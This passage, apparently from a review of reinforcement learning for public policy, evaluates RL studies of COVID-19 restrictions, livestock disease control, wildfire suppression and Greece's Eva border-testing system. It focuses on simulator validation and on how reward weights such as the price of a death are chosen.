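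Suppose the reproduction number fell from 3 to 0.8 in the weeks after a stay-at-home order. In one model, the order caused the whole fall. In another, people would have stayed home out of fear anyway, which would have lowered the number to 1.5, and the order lowered it further to 0.8. Both models reproduce the recorded cases exactly. Without the order, each case would lead to 243 cases in the fifth generation under the first model and about 8 under the second. A policy trained in simulations run with the first model will rely too heavily on stay-at-home orders if the second model is right.

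Comparing regions that acted at different times helps only partly, because the first to act often had the most frightened residents.

Calibration also goes out of date. If a new variant spreads 50% more easily, restrictions that held the reproduction number at 0.8 now leave it at 1.2. A policy trained on the old variant would be based on those restrictions shrinking the outbreak, but cases of the new variant would grow sixfold in ten generations. Fatigue has a similar effect if people comply less with the third lockdown than with the first.

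### The AI Economist

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to design U.S. COVID-19 restrictions and relief payments. Their system, the AI Economist, trains a government and the bodies it governs at the same time. Fifty-one state-level actors, representing the states and Washington, D.C., each set the strictness of their restrictions on a ten-level scale and could change the level at most once every 28 days. A federal actor chose a daily payment of up to about $55 per person and reset it every 90 days.

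Each state had its own compartmental model, in which tighter restrictions lowered the transmission rate linearly after a delay of 29 days. The researchers chose that delay because it gave the strongest correlation in the data. They had inferred infections from recorded deaths, so part of the delay probably reflects the time between catching the virus and dying from it. Tightening restrictions also raised unemployment, an effect that then faded. A state's output was about $321 a day for each person at work, plus any federal payment.

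#### The welfare formula and its weights

Each actor tried to maximise its own version of social welfare:

$$F_i = \alpha_i H_i + (1-\alpha_i) E_i$$

The health index $H_i$ rises as deaths fall, and the economic index $E_i$ rises with output. The researchers scaled both so that minimum restrictions throughout give $H_i = 0$ and $E_i = 1$, and maximum restrictions give the reverse. The weight $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much health counts.

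The economic index falls more for a given loss of output when output is already low. Before scaling, it equals $2 - 1/x$, where $x$ is output as a share of its normal level. A fall in output from 100% to 90% lowers this value by 0.11, and a further fall to 80% lowers it by 0.14. A federal payment raises a state's output, so further closures reduce the index less, which gives the state a reason to be stricter.

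Nobody had written down how much each state valued health against the economy, so the researchers inferred the weights from what states had done. They simulated each state's actual restrictions to find its two scores, then assumed that the best achievable combinations lay on a curve $E = (1-H)^x$ passing through that point. Finally, they chose the weight that made the state's actual position the best one on the curve. Setting the slope of the welfare formula along the curve to zero gives

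$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = x\,(1-H)^{x-1}$$

For a state that scored 0.6 on health and 0.7 on the economy, $x$ would be about 0.39 and the health weight would be 0.41. A state that scored 0.4 on health and 0.8 on the economy would have a health weight of 0.37.

This method treats mistakes as preferences. If the second state closed late because its officials had poor data, the formula would make them appear to care less about health. The method also assumes that actual decisions were the best available, which conflicts with the study's main result that a learned policy could improve on them. Trott and colleagues used the inferred weights to make the comparison with real decisions easier, and they say that anyone applying the method in future should set the priorities first.

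#### What the learned policies achieved

The researchers fitted the simulator to data up to November 2020 and checked it against data from December. They then compared the learned policies with the real ones in simulations running from 22 March 2020 to the end of April 2021.

The learned policies were stricter at first and relaxed sooner. Simulated deaths were considerably lower, but unemployment was higher on average. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and welfare rose for 33 of the 51 state-level actors. Federal payments averaged $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality, which is one reason the states gained less than the federal government.

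The small payments follow largely from how the study scores them. The federal index counts a payment as output when a state receives it, then subtracts the payment and its borrowing cost. A payment can therefore raise the federal score only by persuading states to be stricter, even if it also keeps an unemployed family fed. Quadrupling the federal weight on health relative to the economy raised average payments to $4.4 trillion, about 125 times as much. A finance ministry would need to agree on that weight before treating either figure as a recommendation.

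The learned policies also benefited from hindsight, because Trott and colleagues trained them in a simulator fitted to 2020 data that no governor had in March of that year. The researchers acknowledge this and say the later data stand in for scientific knowledge and experience. But the policies also received the number of days elapsed as an input, and they shifted strongly towards looser restrictions as that number rose. Vaccines always arrived in January 2021 in the simulation, so a policy could learn their timing from this input. The researchers suggest that a practitioner might limit or remove the input.

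#### How well the simulator matched events

When the researchers ran the real restrictions through the simulator, it captured 80% of the variance in unemployment in 2020 and 39% of the variance in COVID-19 deaths, after adjusting for population. For the first four months of 2021, which they had not used for fitting, the figures were 54% and 35%. Predicting later months is a better test than most such studies attempt, but the simulator left about two-thirds of the variation in deaths unexplained, and the test covered only the restrictions that states actually chose.

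The researchers also tested what would happen if they had misjudged the effects of restrictions. They varied the effect on transmission by up to 15% either way and the effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned policies kept their advantage in most combinations and lost it only when the changes were large. However, the learned policies could respond to the altered conditions while the real policies stayed fixed, even though real officials would have responded too. A range of 15% also looks narrow for a simulator that explains so little of the variation in deaths.

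The test did not vary most of the simulator's structural assumptions. The simulator included only one variant, gave people full immunity after vaccination or recovery, and did not let the virus spread between states. It also assumed that a given level of restrictions always had the same effect, regardless of public fatigue, and that everyone within a state faced the same risks. The study is good evidence that RL can handle a problem with many governments and conflicting aims, but much weaker evidence about what those governments should have done. Trott and colleagues do not endorse using the policies for real decisions.

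### How other studies check their simulators

*Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used RL to choose restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures. Six used compartmental models, six used agent-based models and one combined the two. In 11 studies the reward balanced the severity of the epidemic against social or economic costs, but most of these measured the costs only by how strict or how long the restrictions were. The review used search terms that favoured agent-based work, and it does not include the AI Economist.

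All 13 studies report that the learned policy outperformed the alternatives the researchers chose. Bolshov and Chumachenko take this as a sign of strong performance and robustness, although they did not formally assess the studies' quality. Unanimous success is weaker evidence when each team trains and tests its policy in its own simulator, as in the wildfire studies.

Teams calibrated and tested those simulators in very different ways. Some fitted parameters statistically, while others took values from the medical literature or adjusted the model by hand until the simulated epidemic peaked at the right time. The review lists tests on data outside the fitting sample for only two studies. Most of the others checked that their simulator reproduced a past outbreak or agreed with another model. One used an invented network and did no calibration.

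A few of the studies were more rigorous in particular respects. Libin and colleagues trained a policy for closing British schools during an influenza pandemic. For single districts, they also found the best schedule by trying every possibility in a simplified model, and the learned policy came close to it. This shows that the search worked, though the simulator could still misrepresent how influenza spreads. Kompella and colleagues gave their policy only test results and hospital numbers, because officials never know the true number of infections. Wan and colleagues tested theirs in a second model with a different structure, which directly tests whether a result depends on one set of assumptions.

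Guo and colleagues report one of the most striking results, from a simulation of the Seattle area with no vaccines. Their policy ended an outbreak in 41 days with six days of lockdown, while other policies took 118 to 141 days and required longer lockdowns. An official who sees such a large gain should ask how quickly the simulated authorities detect cases and how fully the simulated residents comply. Bolshov and Chumachenko note that most of the models treat compliance as fixed or as a penalty in the reward, though real compliance changes as restrictions continue.

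None of the validation methods in the review tests a policy during a live outbreak. The reviewers call for such tests, in which a policy would support decisions while data arrive late and people change their behaviour.

### Learned rules for livestock disease

Foot-and-mouth disease is a useful case because farms do not move and governments keep records of them. In *Context matters*, Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) trained policies in simulated outbreaks based on the 2001 British epidemic.

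In the first set of experiments, a neural network chose which farms to cull each day. With 30 farms, it did better than culling at random, culling only infected farms, or culling the farms nearest to infected ones. When the farms formed two clusters joined by two bridge farms, it learned to cull both bridge farms before either could pass the infection on. With 120 farms, it did no better than culling only infected farms, even after two weeks of training, because there were far more possible situations than it could explore.

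The second experiment covered 4,001 farms but only one decision. After 12 days of undetected spread and a week of culling infected farms, managers had to choose between culling and vaccinating all farms within 3 km of an infected one. The policy used two facts, the number of infected farms and the area they covered, so the researchers could print it as a map that a vet could read. The policy nearly always chose vaccination when crews could dispose of few carcasses and culling when they could dispose of many. At intermediate capacities, the choice depended on the outbreak.

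Outbreaks under this policy were 2.6 days shorter on average than under a fixed choice. The average difference is small because the two options usually gave similar results, and the policy helped most in rare, extreme outbreaks. But every training outbreak started from the same four farms. When Probert and colleagues started outbreaks at random places, the policy performed only about as well as the fixed choices. The result for random starting places is more relevant to an agency, which doesn't know where the next outbreak will begin.

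### Learning during an outbreak

The policies described so far were complete before the simulated outbreak began. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that updates as data arrive. Every ten days, the system takes in the latest number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care, revises its estimates of how fast the virus spreads under each of four levels of restriction, and simulates the next 100 days. It repeats those simulations with 25 sets of plausible parameter values, so the choice of restrictions reflects uncertainty about the virus.

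The researchers compared two kinds of policy. One tightens restrictions each time the number of intensive care patients passes one of three thresholds. The other uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They also tested a version of Q-learning that learned only from the outbreak itself, without simulating ahead. It reacted late and did worse than the government had. With a decision every ten days, it had 30 chances in 300 days to learn about 800 combinations of patient numbers and restrictions. An agency that wants a learned policy during an epidemic therefore has little choice but to use a simulator.

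In a simulated replay of England's epidemic from August 2020 to June 2021, both policies could substantially reduce the burden on intensive care. Their broad advice was to intervene slightly earlier and relax strict measures somewhat earlier. The AI Economist's policies had a similar pattern, but this agreement is weak support for the advice because both simulators were built on the assumption that the level of restrictions directly determines transmission.

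The test also favoured the new policies. Iannucci and colleagues fitted their simulator to the intensive care data from the whole period, then validated it against the same data. They scored the policies in this simulator, which has the same structure as the model the policies use to plan. The system had to learn four transmission rates, but it was never tested on an epidemic that worked differently from its model.

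The results also depend on the assumed cost of restrictions. Under the lowest of the three cost settings, the thirtieth consecutive day of full lockdown costs as much as 4,800 occupied intensive care beds. Under the highest, it costs as much as 19,200, nearly four times the number at which the researchers assumed the system would collapse. As the cost rose, the policies avoided strict measures, and more patients ended up in intensive care. The researchers describe the cost function as illustrative and invite others to replace it.

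### The British cull of 2001

Models had already guided a major decision in a real epidemic. Foot-and-mouth disease reached Britain in early 2001, and the government banned animal movements four days after the first reported case, according to *Disease Prevention versus Data Privacy*. The disease went on to infect about 2,000 farms. Modellers advised the government to cull more widely and more quickly, killing animals on infected farms within 24 hours of diagnosis and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. Disease control killed 4.2 million animals, and *Parallels, differences and lessons* describes the modellers' role as controversial at the time and afterwards. The models were conventional ones that compared a few options and did not use RL, but the same question about evidence applies to them.

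*Wrong, but Useful* points out that the models' forecasts of the epidemic's course look very impressive compared with what happened later. Professor David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, defended the models to a parliamentary inquiry. He said they were more than generic computer exercises because they used features, such as incubation periods, learned from the early stages of this particular outbreak.

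That is a good reason to trust a forecast, but a weaker reason to credit the neighbouring-farm cull with the decline. The movement ban and the faster slaughter of infected farms were also reducing spread. Suppose crews culled 1,000 neighbouring farms and the epidemic then shrank. If 200 of those farms were about to become infectious, the cull prevented a lot of spread. If only 20 were, the other measures probably caused most of the decline. The number of diagnosed farms could be similar in both cases, and nobody could observe which of the culled farms would have become infectious.

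Later analysis did not remove this uncertainty. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, say that key aspects of how the epidemic spread "remain unexplained". Ferguson had been one of the modellers in 2001. To estimate transmission, the two researchers assumed that farms culled without a diagnosis had not been infectious, even if some were infected. They call this a simplification, and it affects the farms at the centre of the dispute.

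In *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could have identified the best response early enough to be useful. They replayed the 2001 outbreak week by week, fitting a model only to the data available at each point. They compared seven responses by the number of animals each would kill, and repeated the comparison using data from the whole outbreak.

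Early forecasts of outbreak size were very poor. With one week of data, the average forecast for the vaccination options was ten times as high as with the complete data. The ranking of the options was much better. Vaccination ranked first throughout, and by the fifth week the full ranking matched the one based on the complete data. From the fourth to the tenth week, the best option without vaccination was the one most like the actual policy, which included neighbouring farms.

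The second week was more dangerous because the legal minimum, culling infected farms and their known contacts, looked about as good as three stronger options, when with complete data it looked very poor. The ranking improved the following week mainly because the model had a better estimate of which farms had undetected infections. It had earlier wrongly placed some in northern Scotland. The pattern was similar for a smaller outbreak in Japan in 2010, where the model identified the best three options by the second week.

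This is encouraging, because officials need to know which option is better more than they need an exact forecast. But Probert and colleagues checked the model's early rankings only against its later ones, not against the real effects of culling or vaccination. If the model overstated how well vaccines work, both rankings would share the mistake. Counting only animals culled also favours vaccination, because the study assumed that vaccinated cattle could live and enter the food chain. A government worried about export bans might have ranked the options differently.

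### The record of the US Scenario Modeling Hub

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub provides a rarer kind of evidence because its teams published projections before the events they described. From February 2021 to November 2022, the Hub ran 16 rounds with four to nine teams each, and released 14 of them to the public. In each round, every team projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under the same four scenarios. For example, the four scenarios might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

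Unlike a forecast, which tries to predict what will happen, a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held. It can therefore miss the actual outcome because those conditions didn't hold or because the model was wrong about their effects. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed these two sources of error separately.

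Unexpected variants overturned the assumptions in seven of the Hub's 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub cancelled another round when Omicron emerged before its release. Teams also needed about five weeks to turn scenarios into published projections. A policy trained in a simulator would have the same problem. If its training assumed a single variant, as the AI Economist's did, an agency should expect to retrain and retest it within months.

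Howerton and colleagues then looked only at the weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality. A typical single model's 95% intervals contained the true result only 40% to 42% of the time. When the Hub combined the models, coverage rose to between 78% and 80%. The abstract describes coverage as near target, which is generous for the 95% intervals, but the improvement over single models is large.

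The record provides the least evidence about restrictions. Three of the early rounds included scenarios about measures such as closures and distancing, but the evaluators could not check the assumptions about those measures against data. The Hub's results therefore show how well teams projected the epidemic as a whole, but provide little evidence of whether their models correctly estimated the effect of restrictions, which a lockdown policy depends on.

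### What several independent models add

The method of combining models affects the combined projection. Suppose half the models project 9,000 to 11,000 hospital admissions next month and the other half project 19,000 to 21,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 14,000 to 16,000, which lies outside every model's range. The Hub instead averaged the models' probabilities, which preserves the disagreement and gives a range of roughly 9,000 to 21,000. From the fourth round, it also trimmed the highest and lowest values. The combined projection ranked first for 19 of 42 targets, more often than any single model, and was among the top three for 39.

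For an agency choosing between policies, the main benefit of using several models is checking whether they rank the policies the same way. Suppose each of five models has a 70% chance of correctly identifying the better of two policies. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if the models' errors are independent, but no more often than a single model if all five make the same wrong assumption about compliance. Teams that use the same data and scenario assumptions are likely to make partly correlated errors, which may help explain why even the Hub's combined intervals were too narrow.

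The most informative test would be to train a policy in one team's simulator and run it in simulators that other teams built separately. An agency could then see whether the policy still did better than a simple threshold rule, and which assumptions made it fail. Projections like the Hub's could not be used for this test, because teams submit finished results for fixed scenarios, while a learned policy chooses each action after observing the effects of the last. Each team would have to run its model one decision at a time and feed the results back to the policy. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes existing shared software for collecting and combining the results, so the main extra work would be connecting the policy to each model.

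## Evidence about which objective to use

Every estimate described so far depends on a reward function that somebody chose. If analysts train and score a policy with the same function, the policy will look good even when the function leaves out something the public cares about.

### The price of preventing a death

Evidence about how a disease spreads cannot determine how much an agency should value preventing a death, yet that value can change which policy the agency should choose. Suppose epidemic policy A leads to 1,000 deaths and costs $10 billion, while policy B leads to 1,500 deaths and costs $6 billion. Policy A prevents 500 more deaths for an extra $4 billion, or $8 million per death averted. An agency that values preventing a death at $5 million should therefore choose B, while one that values it at $10 million should choose A.

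The dollar value an agency places on preventing a death affects how much evidence it needs. If B might lead to between 1,300 and 1,700 deaths, the turning point could be between $5.7 million and $13.3 million. An agency that values preventing a death at $3 million can choose B without further study, but one that values it at $8 million needs a better estimate.

Researchers often set these exchange rates themselves. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to decide each week which of India's 640 districts to lock down. At the end of each simulated year, a district's reward was

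$$R = a - \left(250{,}000\,\frac{\text{deaths}}{\text{population}} + 100{,}000\,\frac{\text{infections}}{\text{population}} + \frac{\text{days locked down}}{364}\right)$$

where $a$ is a constant that does not affect learning. In an average district of 2 million people, a week of lockdown costs as much as 0.15 deaths, which the researchers' summary rounds to 0.1 deaths per million people. A whole year of lockdown costs as much as 8 deaths or 20 infections. If lockdown cost each resident only $10 a week, the formula would put the price of preventing one death at about $130 million, before counting infections.

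The learned policy locked down many districts early and released them slowly. In simulation it used fewer lockdowns than two simple threshold rules and led to fewer infections and deaths, so its advantage over those rules does not depend on the price assigned to a death, although that price does affect how strict the best policy should be. Khadilkar and colleagues describe the costs as fully adjustable and warn against using the results for public policy without context. But a minister can challenge a cost stated as "$8 million per death" far more easily than one stated as a multiplier of 250,000.

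### Asking the public and stakeholders

In a stated-preference survey, researchers ask people what they would give up for a better outcome. Suppose respondents would pay an average of $80 to cut their yearly risk of dying from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $8 million for one fewer expected death. The same method can put a dollar value on smoke or school closures, which nobody buys or sells directly.

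The main weakness is that answers often change little with the size of the risk reduction. If the same people would also pay $80 for a reduction five times as large, the implied price falls to $1.6 million and the agency should choose B. Asking different respondents about different reductions can expose this problem. Richer people can also pay more, so using the answers unadjusted gives extra weight to wealthier districts.

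In multi-criteria analysis, officials, residents and experts agree on a list of criteria and a weight for each. Analysts usually score the options from 0 for the worst on a criterion to 1 for the best, so the trade-off that the weights imply depends on which options are compared. Suppose a group gives deaths 60% of the weight and cost 40%. If the only options are A and B, those weights imply $12 million per death and A wins. If someone adds a policy that leads to 5,000 deaths and costs $5 billion, the same weights imply about $1.9 million per death and B wins, although nobody has changed their mind and the new policy comes last.

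A facilitator can avoid this by asking about actual amounts, such as how much more it matters to prevent 500 deaths than to save $4 billion. The AI Economist's health and economic indices have the same weakness, because their scales depend on the results of minimum and maximum restrictions.

### Inferring an objective from past decisions

An agency's past choices are also some evidence of its priorities. A ministry that chose B over A apparently valued preventing a death at less than $8 million. But this assumes that officials expected 1,500 deaths under B. If they expected 1,100, their choice shows only that they valued preventing a death at less than $40 million. An analyst therefore needs the forecasts that officials saw as well as the decisions they made.

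The larger problem, as with the AI Economist, is circularity. The weights are inferred by treating past decisions as the best available, so they are a poor basis for judging whether a new policy would improve on those decisions. They are more useful for prompting discussion. Officials who learn that their record implies a weight of $2 million per death can say whether they accept that figure or regret some of the decisions.

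### Leaving the weights open

Analysts can also postpone the choice of weights and show officials the trade-offs. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such policies. Suppose policy C leads to 1,200 deaths and costs $7.8 billion. Then A, B and C are all on the front. A is best for anyone who values preventing a death at more than $11 million, B is best for anyone who values it at less than $6 million, and C is best for anyone in between. Officials who disagree about the exact value may still agree on C if their values all fall in that middle range.

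A front can also include policies that a search with fixed weights would miss. If C cost $9 billion, it would still be on the front, but whatever price were placed on each death, either A or B would score better. Officials might still want C if hospitals could cope with the epidemic under C but not under B.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated COVID-19 outbreak. It uses separate rewards for infections, deaths and economic harm, and trains one network to adjust its choices to the outcomes a user asks for. The network sets closures, quarantine and vaccination on scales from 0 to 10. In 50-day simulations of a British-sized population, a request for balance produced moderate measures, all below 3. A request to suppress infections produced strong early measures that eased later. When the aim was to minimise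 economic loss, the network used no measures, and infections and deaths were several times higher.

These results show that one network can follow different priorities, but the front depends on how the researchers measured each objective. They defined economic harm as

$$\text{closure level} + 5 \times \text{quarantine level} \times \frac{\text{infected}}{\text{susceptible}}$$

and did not calibrate it to real costs. Vaccination does not appear in the formula, so it is free. Adding vaccination to the policy with no measures would therefore have reduced infections at no economic cost, which means that policy was not really Pareto-optimal in their simulator. The simulator's total cases also differed from recorded totals by between 29% (UK) and 91% (US) on average, so the distances between points on the front are uncertain too.

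### Turning comparisons and plain language into rewards

Most people find it easier to compare two outcomes than to write a formula. Methods that learn from comparisons usually produce the outcomes by running policies, which is slow in a large simulator and unacceptable in a real epidemic. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses imaginary outcomes instead. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first choose a few measurable features together, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. A program then generates pairs of outcomes to compare that differ on at most two features, selecting the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

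One version of the method assumes that the chance of someone preferring outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot\Phi_1 - w\cdot\Phi_2)}}$$

where $\Phi$ lists an outcome's total on each feature and $w$ lists the weights. If outcome 1 scores 2 points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The program looks for the weights that best explain the answers it received.

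The researchers tested the method on simulators of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known objectives for each. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward function directly, and measured how well each result ranked 500 simulated trajectories. One insulin objective gave priority to health risks. When a language model wrote the reward function for it from the kind of description a careful official might write, the rank correlation was 0.27, meaning about 64% of pairs were in the right order. When a language model instead answered comparisons based on the same description, the correlation was 0.85, or about 93% of pairs. With a much more detailed description, the correlation for the directly written function was 0.21. The comparison method also did better in most other tests, but it did worse on one traffic objective.

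No human stakeholders took part, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to judge outcomes that could never happen. People would also need a lot of time. The researchers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons when a known formula supplied the answers, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to complete 1,000.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a language model to turn an official's goal, written in ordinary English, into a reward function. The researchers tested it in a simulation based on anonymised records of 7,668 mothers from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can phone only some of the women who might stop listening, so a policy must choose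 whom to call. The researchers wrote 16 goals, such as giving priority to the oldest mothers. For each goal, the language model proposed reward functions, a program trained a policy on each one, and the language model then compared which groups had benefited and revised its proposals. The rewards counted listening to messages, which is a proxy for health.

On a scale where 0 means choosing women at random and 1 means training on the intended reward, the method averaged 0.93 and a policy trained to value all women equally averaged 0.57. The equal-value policy may have been excellent for its own objective, but it lost much of its advantage over random choice when the researchers scored it by other goals.

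The language model had trouble with vague goals. For example, the researchers used "technically challenged" to mean women who relied on a phone belonging to their husband or family. In one proposal, the model also favoured women who could not read or who took calls in the evening. After revision, it favoured women who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through certain health organisations. Newer language models would probably do better than the 2024 system, but none can determine which meaning an official intended without clarification. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts check which groups benefit and intervene if the policy does not serve the intended goal.

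### What a single average leaves out

A total can hide who bears the losses. The Indian formula divides deaths by a district's population but gives a day of lockdown the same weight in every district. One death in a district of 200,000 people counts as much as ten deaths in a district of 2 million. The formula gives equal weight to districts rather than to people, a choice officials could easily overlook.

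Crowded places can also fare much worse under a policy that looks fair. When Chen and Zilka raised daily contacts from 10 to 20 per person and held the economic cost constant, peak infections rose nearly 16-fold and peak deaths 15-fold. Keeping infections under control in the more crowded setting nearly tripled the economic cost. A national average would hide this, so analysts should report deaths and costs separately for dense areas, poorer districts and any other group that officials have a duty to protect.

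A policy with a lower average cost can also carry a higher risk of rare disaster. Suppose one fire policy costs $10 million every year, while another costs $5 million in 99 years out of 100 and $400 million in the other. The second is cheaper on average, at about $9 million a year. But its average cost in the worst 1% of years, which statisticians call *conditional value at risk*, is $400 million, compared with $10 million for the first. A national government might accept that risk, but a small county could go bankrupt. The average is also sensitive to how often the bad year comes. If it came twice a century, the second policy would average about $13 million a year and be worse on both measures.

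As the lightning-fire example showed, the discount factor alone can determine whether suppressing a fire scores better than letting it burn. The people who will live near the forest in thirty years cannot answer a survey or join a stakeholder panel, which is a good reason to report results for more than one discount factor.

Finally, a proxy can improve while the outcome that matters gets worse. In the Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), Chief Tom Schultz presents it as progress that the area burned in 2025 was nearly half the ten-year average, despite the most fire starts since 2016. The reduction may have spared many communities. But total acres burned includes both mild fires that clear undergrowth and severe ones that kill the forest. A policy trained to minimise that total would lead an agency to fight both, even if the fuel left unburned made later fires worse.

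### Scoring every policy under every objective

Once analysts have estimated the deaths and costs under each policy, they can score every policy using each party's weights. The table shows the results for policies A, B and C, using three invented parties. Each figure is how much worse a policy is than the best one under that party's weights, in billions of dollars.

| Party and its price per death averted | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
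|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, $14 million | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Survey of the public, $8 million | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finance ministry, $4 million | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Policy C is the best choice for only one party, but it is at most $0.6 billion worse than any other party's favourite. Readers would not see this in a report that scored each policy only by the objective it was designed for. If the parties measure outcomes in different units, analysts can use a common scale like the one in the ARMMAN study, where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best policy under each party's objective.

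Analysts can apply the same method to the four forest constituencies in Oregon. They need to save each component of the reward, such as smoke, timber and firefighting costs, because they cannot recover the components from a total. The method cannot reveal a loss that every party's formula omits, so someone still has to look for missing losses.

### The 2026 return to full suppression

An agency can change its objective faster than researchers can validate a policy. In May 2025, Schultz told Forest Service staff that there might be "very limited opportunities" to use natural fires to reduce future ones (*Wildfire letter of intent 2025*, 2025). Less than a year later, his 2026 letter placed every unplanned fire on national forest land under a full suppression strategy. The Interior Department's order dates from 8 April 2026, according to *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026). By comparison,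 four years passed between the first study with the Deschutes simulator and the policies that McGregor and colleagues found with it.

Officials and reporters describe the change differently. In an announcement by USDA (2026), which oversees the Forest Service, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins spoke of continuing "our full suppression strategy". AP's *'Full suppression'* (2026) calls the change a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire as a tool. Schultz's letters partly support both accounts. In 2025 he already wanted crews to attack small fires quickly, but he left room for exceptions.

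Officials may have changed their orders without changing their values. Richards (2026), in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum justified the order by saying that small fires could quickly become dangerous in this year's conditions. If that is the whole reason, the old objective may still be right, because a policy that takes drought into account would also suppress more fires in a dry year. But if officials now care more about immediate protection and less about future fuel, analysts need to write a new reward function and search for a policy again.

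Critics of the order emphasise its longer-term effects. CalMatters' *As wildfires rage, California braces for Trump's firefighting overhaul* (2026) describes scientists' warnings about forest health, and Chaney (2026), in *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of*, points to the fuel that built up under the old 10 a.m. rule. These critics could share the government's objective but disagree with its forecast, or they could accept the forecast but give later decades more weight. Scoring the same simulated fires over five years and over fifty would help to distinguish these disagreements.

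The reorganisation may also change whose objective counts. Brian Fennessy, who heads the new Wildland Fire Service, argued in August that firefighters, not land agencies, will decide when a fire may burn. A fire service that the public blames for burned houses may weigh the same outcomes differently from an agency responsible for habitat. Analysts who have saved the reward components can quickly rescore an existing policy under the new objective. Rescoring will show whether the policy is still acceptable, but finding the best policy for that objective requires a new search and validation.

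### Fixed weights or discretion

Officials who set the weights before they see any results cannot adjust them to favour a policy they already prefer. In the table, A, B and C each rank first at some price between $4 million and $14 million, so an official who chose the price after seeing the results could justify any of them. Fixed weights also help staff treat similar cases alike, and give legislators and courts a stated judgement to examine. Training a policy on a single reward requires numerical weights, so programmers will choose them if officials don't.

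There are also good reasons to keep some discretion. People often work out what they value by looking at real options, and a formula agreed before a crisis may leave out something that matters during it, such as hospitals running out of staff. Officials who must publish a price for a death may also choose one that is easy to defend instead of one they would act on. Greek officials refused to fix a cut-off when they used a learned policy for COVID-19 testing at their borders.

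Committing to a range of weights addresses most of these concerns. If officials agree in advance on $6 million to $11 million per death, C is best across the range and they need not argue about the exact figure. If the range were $4 million to $8 million, B would be best below $6 million and C above it, and officials would have to choose between B and C and publish their reasons. They could still go outside the range in an emergency, provided they recorded who made the decision, why, and when the agency would review it.

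## Evidence from a system in use: COVID-19 testing at Greek borders

From 6 August to 1 November 2020, a reinforcement learning system called Eva chose which arriving travellers Greece tested for COVID-19 at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, the academics and Greek health experts who developed Eva, describes its design and results. Unlike the policies in the simulation studies, Eva made real decisions, and its records allow a fairly credible comparison with other ways of allocating the same tests.

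### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece could not test everyone, because the machines that process accurate PCR tests had a waiting list of three to six months. Officials set a daily number of tests for each point of entry. In August and September about 42,000 households a day filed an arrival form, and health workers tested about 17% of arriving households.

The form asked for country and region of origin, age group and gender. Eva used the answers to sort travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week, a regression on the previous two weeks of results identified places with clearly more infections than the rest of their country, and these became separate types. Age and gender never produced a new type, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

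Eva then estimated each type's *prevalence*, the share of its travellers who were infected. Only about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive, so the raw results were very unreliable for types with few travellers. To steady them, Eva pulled each estimate towards an average:

$$\hat r = \frac{x + S\,r_0}{n + S}$$

Here $x$ of the type's $n$ recent tests were positive, $r_0$ is the average prevalence for countries under the same travel rules, and $S$ sets how much weight that average gets. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.2% and $S$ is 200. One positive in 50 tests is a raw rate of 2%, but the adjusted estimate is 0.56%. Ten positives in 5,000 tests give 0.2% with or without the adjustment.

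Next, Eva had to divide the tests between types with high estimates and types with uncertain ones. It gave each type a score $\lambda$ that solves

$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,\hat r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(R,\lambda)\right]$$

where $R$ is the type's true prevalence, which is uncertain, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If there is no uncertainty, the score equals the estimate. Suppose instead that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a type has a 90% chance of having no infections and a 10% chance of having a prevalence of 1%. Its estimated prevalence is 0.1%, but its score is 0.53%, so it gets a test ahead of a type known to be at 0.5%.

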